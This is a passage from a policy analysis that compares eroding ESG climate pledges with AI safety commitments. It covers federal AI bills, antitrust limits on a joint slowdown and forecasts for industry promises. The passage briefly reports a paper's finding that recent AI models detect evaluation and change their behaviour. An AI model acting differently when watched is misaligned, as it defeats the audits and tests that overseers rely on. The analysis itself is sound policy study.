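| Asset managers' 2050 requirement | December 2020 | Dropped in October 2025 | 4 years, 10 months |

The climate pledges lasted longest, but this doesn't mean that pledges are generally more durable than laws. The table includes only commitments that weakened, and nobody attacked the pledges for the first several years. Companies also tend to fight a law hardest just before it starts to cost them money, and all three laws in the table were weakened before most of the companies they covered had to comply.

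Laws and pledges also weaken in different ways. A company can't withdraw from a law, so one departure can't set off a series of others, as happened when the climate alliances emptied. Changing a law takes a vote or a court ruling, which makes it much harder to drop the commitment quietly. But a single vote can release every company at once, including those that would have kept a voluntary promise.

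### The federal proposals of 2026

OpenAI's federal blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would copy the main parts of the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. It would also require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a detailed critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, makes three main objections.

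- Congress could switch off the state laws immediately, but the tests, standards and auditors that are supposed to replace them don't exist yet. For some years there might be no working law at either level.
- The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on it. Nor does anyone have an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.
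- CAISI couldn't block a model, and a company could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

Khan also points out that the annual audits would test only whether a company follows its own framework, a weakness they share with the Accord's audits.

Anthropic has made several quite different proposals. In June it suggested a regime like aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses almost the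 same numbers to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for.

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would require the government to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies", but said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

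Requiring a court's approval protects companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, a protection Anthropic has had particular reason to want since its dispute with the Pentagon. But proof that a catastrophe is imminent may arrive too late to prevent it. The tests for biological weapons that Anthropic found inconclusive would probably not have persuaded a judge.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

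1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training, through a defined administrative process.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of employees.
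4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

This is much stricter than the leaked draft, which had no licensing and left the decision to a court. Amodei argues that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its promise to pause, but here it supports a rule that would also restrain competitors.

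The speed limit has the measurement problem that Khan identified in OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic and METR struggled to settle whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, and a regulator would have to settle that question for companies that might not cooperate. A fixed waiting period is easier to enforce because the regulator mostly has to check dates, though someone still has to decide which models are strong enough to trigger it.

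Another objection is that American companies might lose their lead to China if they slowed down. Amodei's answer would be to tighten controls on chip exports, block Chinese access to data centres abroad, and protect models better against theft. It is unclear whether those measures would give American companies enough time, and a law that depended on them would be vulnerable if they failed.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that Trump would veto anything they passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may cooperate because they have seen what inaction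 led to.

The new Congress may affect voluntary commitments even if it passes nothing. If companies make promises mainly to prevent laws, they will probably offer more early in 2027, while a law looks possible, and start cutting them back if a veto makes it clear that none is coming.

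## How far does the comparison between ESG and AI safety hold?

The comparison holds best for joint promises. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would face much the same antitrust attack as the climate alliances did, and subscribers have already sued over one alleged agreement. The comparison holds less well for safeguards against accidents, because an AI company may face lawsuits when its own model causes harm, while a bank suffers little from the warming its loans help cause.

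### The argument from analogy

1. Companies made both kinds of promise largely for the sake of their reputations.
2. Keeping the promises costs a company money, and most of the benefit goes to other people.
3. Both lost federal support in 2025.
4. ESG promises eroded under these conditions.
5. AI safety commitments will therefore probably erode in much the same way.

Reputation matters in both cases, but for different reasons. A climate target improved a bank's ESG rating without making its loans any better for borrowers. Someone who gives an AI agent access to their email cares whether it stays within its instructions, so careful testing is partly a selling point. Safeguards against biological weapons are less of a selling point, because most customers notice them only when they block a harmless question.

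The claim about costs and benefits is only partly true of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $50 million safeguard prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 5% chance of happening. The accident would cost the company $400 million and everyone else $3 billion. The safeguard is worth $170 million to society but only $20 million to the company, which won't pay for it without some other reason. If the courts made the company cover half of the outsiders' losses, the safeguard would be worth $95 million to it, and it would pay even without a voluntary commitment. Banks rarely face this kind of liability, because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular loan.

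Hostile state officials were enough to frighten most members out of the insurers' alliance in 2023, while Biden was president, so the claim about 2025 gets the history of ESG wrong. AI safety lost federal support in 2025 but regained some in 2026, when the president signed the Accord. The insurers' experience suggests that a friendly White House may not protect a commitment from state officials or private lawsuits.

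ESG promises also eroded unevenly, and joint promises eroded far more than companies' own long-term targets. If AI commitments followed exactly the same pattern, joint promises by politically exposed companies would fail first, while individual promises would formally remain but with weaker short-term requirements. Anthropic's policy already fits this description of individual promises fairly well.

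### Reasons to expect AI commitments to be weaker

AI companies are in a faster race than banks are. A bank that turns down an oil company loses the profit on one loan, but an AI company that waits may lose its place among the leaders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, although no lab can slow down alone without falling behind.

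Six AI signatories can negotiate more easily than 140 banks and are easier for outsiders to monitor. But if one of the six refuses to slow down, the other five have much less reason to slow down themselves. A few companies that control most of a market also look more like a cartel than a large group does.

Capability thresholds are harder to measure than emissions. To escape an emissions target, a company usually has to miss it, change it or stop reporting, but to escape a capability threshold it may only have to conclude that its model hasn't reached it. Anthropic's AI research threshold, for example, was hard to judge even with good data.

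*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent AI models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, whereas a bank's loan portfolio stays the same when an auditor measures it. The paper compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by leading developers as the weakest in institutional design. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and the paper can't separate the effects of weak design from those of powerful models. Better audits should help if weak design is the main problem, but even an honest auditor may miss something important if the problem is the models themselves.

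Texas used its power as a customer against BlackRock, but the federal government has more ways to influence AI companies, since it buys their models, tests them and may regulate them. Their leaders also have personal ties to the administration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Executives who value good relations that highly may be reluctant to risk them over a safety promise, though the donation doesn't show that OpenAI changed any of its own.

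### Reasons to expect them to be stronger

AI companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, many of whom are worried. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) counts 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help buy time for safety work. A company that openly abandoned its commitments might lose some of these employees. But the signatories did not threaten to resign, and a researcher who dislikes the race has few places to go because the other leading companies are racing too.

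In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Americans are much more divided by party on climate change than on AI. An official who attacks an AI safety commitment therefore can't count on their own voters' support the way an opponent of ESG often could.

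AI incidents keep drawing attention back to safety. Floods and fires did the same for climate change without saving the climate alliances, but investigators can often trace a hack to the company whose model carried it out, which makes the hack much more useful to a regulator or a plaintiff. Several years with few incidents would weaken the pressure on AI companies, even if their models were becoming more dangerous.

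### Could antitrust law break up AI safety cooperation?

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, so the legal risk for AI companies depends on what they agree to do. No court has ruled on AI safety cooperation, so the ratings below are inferences from these rules.

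| Form of cooperation | What a plaintiff might allege | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | The companies also exchanged prices or product plans | Low, if they share only what they need to |
| Joint safety standards | The standards shut out smaller rivals | Moderate, and lower if the standards are optional |
| Coordinated slowdown | Competitors agreed to restrict output | High |

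An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

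The companies could reply that a short delay improves the product. Customers may not want an agent that breaks into other people's computers, so an agreement that prevents this could enlarge the market. A court might accept that argument for a narrow agreement to fix a known flaw before release, but the argument would be harder to make for a general agreement to develop AI more slowly.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

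On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies reduced the value of the subscriptions by agreeing to slow development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

Much of the alleged agreement took place in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies agreed with his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs also cite "Pacing the Frontier", because employees of several companies had signed it. Texas used public climate commitments in a similar way in its case against BlackRock.

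The subscribers' evidence of an agreement looks weaker than Texas's. Agreeing that everyone should slow down is different from agreeing to do it, and Amodei had asked the government to mediate or at least enable the companies' talks, which suggests he thought they still needed permission. Texas could also point to several years of votes and investments, while the subscribers sued six days after the essay. But the BlackRock case survived an early request to dismiss it even without direct evidence of a conspiracy, so the AI companies can't assume the subscribers' case will end quickly.

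The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which antitrust law permits. Climate investors could also act alone, but that option is much less useful to AI companies because their rivals may get ahead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. Companies might solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but they would then risk antitrust liability.

### Sharing information and setting standards

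AI companies already cooperate on a smaller scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. But the International Center for Law & Economics, citing a Bloomberg report from April 2026, says the companies were unsure how much they could legally share.

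A company can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for advice, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. It adds that SpaceXAI and smaller developers don't belong to the forum. Lawfare describes fear of antitrust scrutiny as an obstacle to safety cooperation in general, and quotes Anthropic asking for more clarity.

Companies may fear antitrust law more than the legal danger warrants. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies, because several existing legal routes offer some protection (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He is probably right about narrow work such as warning one another of an attack. But a commitment can fail even if it is legal, as the insurers' alliance did without any court ruling against it.

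### What officials and experts have said

Federal officials have been hostile to a broad antitrust exemption. On 15 September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep out new competitors while an exemption let the established companies stop competing with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar complaint from the administration after AI companies approached Congress and regulators.

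*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also called the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it offered a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could preserve the leaders' advantage. It could also erode that advantage if smaller developers kept working while the leaders waited.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to antitrust experts and published their answers anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily than a law. That flexibility is useful while the technology is changing, but it also means a new administration could quickly remove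 the protection a joint commitment depended on.

### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a narrower exemption. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers risks such as weapons development, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft of models by foreign adversaries.

- Companies could share information and assistance about these risks in good faith.
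- They could also agree to delay or limit training, testing, use or release, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction.
- A company that someone sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. No more than an "insubstantial part" of its action could serve another purpose.
- The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement by showing that it would probably increase AI risks overall.

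This would help a company win a lawsuit, but the company would still bear the burden of being sued, which helped drive members out of the climate alliances. "Exclusively" is also a hard standard to meet. A company six months behind the leader may join a pause out of sincere concern for safety and still benefit from the chance to catch up.

The notices would be exempt from public disclosure. This could protect details an attacker might exploit, but outsiders might not know a pause existed, so they couldn't tell when a company had left it.

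An earlier House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would require notice to the FTC as well, and would remove the protection if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The Senate bill is safer for companies because the Attorney General would have to prove the case in court. Under the House text, a pause could depend on the FTC, whose chairman has already said he is suspicious.

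The sponsors present the exemption mainly as a defence against China. In a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Banks said that America must not lose the AI race. This argument gives Republicans a reason to support cooperation, which they never had with climate alliances. But it justifies information sharing much better than a slowdown. An Attorney General who thought a pause would let China catch up could argue that the pause increased the overall risk and ask a court to end it.

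Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Even an enacted protection may not last. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that the law shielding companies that share information about cyber threats has only been extended temporarily, until 11 December 2026. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend it through 2035.

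### Is climate the wrong comparison?

A sceptic could argue that ESG commitments threatened the oil, gas and coal industries, which employ many people and have powerful allies in Texas and other states. No comparable industry loses customers when an AI company tests a model for dangerous abilities. An AI disaster could also ruin the company responsible within weeks, while a bank can finance oil for decades without suffering much from climate change. On this view, a better comparison is with the voluntary safety groups in aviation and nuclear power that Simpson and colleagues studied.

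This is a good reason not to expect AI testing to provoke the same campaign as climate targets. But AI safety does have opponents when it conflicts with their interests. The Pentagon objected to limits on military use, investors in AI have funded a campaign against regulation, and some subscribers object to a joint slowdown. Aviation and nuclear power also have strict regulators, which frontier AI companies in the United States still lack.

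More importantly, climate promises could fail without political opposition. Companies were already quietly dropping emissions targets before the American backlash, and an AI company could do the same with an inconvenient promise. ESG therefore helps show how AI commitments might fail, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many will fail or how soon.

### What is likely to happen to the White House Accord?

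The forecasts for the Accord and for Anthropic's policy are inferences from the earlier cases.

The Accord will probably still have most of its signatories in December 2027. Monitoring and audits cost little compared with what these companies spend on AI, so the direct cost of compliance (K) is low. The expected political punishment for compliance (P) is also low, because the president signed the document. Leaving would be conspicuous and might offend him. The companies made the promise jointly, but its controls don't restrict output, so they carry less antitrust risk than a slowdown would. That risk could grow if the companies discussed release dates at the meetings where they update their standards.

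Non-performance is the most likely form of erosion, because a company can hire an auditor on time and then ask it to do little. Several developments by December 2027 would support this forecast.

- A signatory still has no external auditor or evaluator at the end of March 2027, three months after the agreed date.
- No company can show that an outsider has completed an assessment.
- A model causes a serious incident through a system that the company kept outside the audit.

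The lack of a published audit would be weaker evidence, because none of the Accord's four layers requires publication. The forecast would look wrong if an auditor found a serious failure and the company held back a model until it had fixed the problem.

The Accord might also become unnecessary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. If a law imposed the same duties, a company that stopped mentioning the Accord wouldn't have abandoned much.

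### What is likely to happen to Anthropic's policy?

Anthropic's policy document itself will probably survive through 2027. The policy is an individual promise, so it avoids most of the antitrust risk. Its reports are fairly cheap to produce, and no official is known to have objected to them. Dated copies of every version make changes to the text easy to find, and the company's staff, outside reviewers and now shareholders all give it a reason to be careful about breaking the policy.

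The requirements in Anthropic's policy are less secure. Anthropic revises the policy often and can do so again whenever a requirement becomes too expensive. If the requirements weaken, it will most likely be through open revision. The protections against chemical and biological misuse are probably the most secure, because Anthropic has already built them and state law requires it to publish and follow a framework covering similar risks. The projects triggered by reaching the AI research threshold are more vulnerable, especially unusually strong security, which could be expensive and slow research.

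The first evidence should come in January, when Anthropic may resume training its next model. Resuming without saying what has improved would be an early sign of erosion. Stronger signs later in 2027 would include a gap of more than six months between Risk Reports, a new version that weakens outside review, and a higher AI research threshold that releases the company from work it has already promised. If Anthropic published a safety standard that its next model must meet, that would be good evidence against the forecast.
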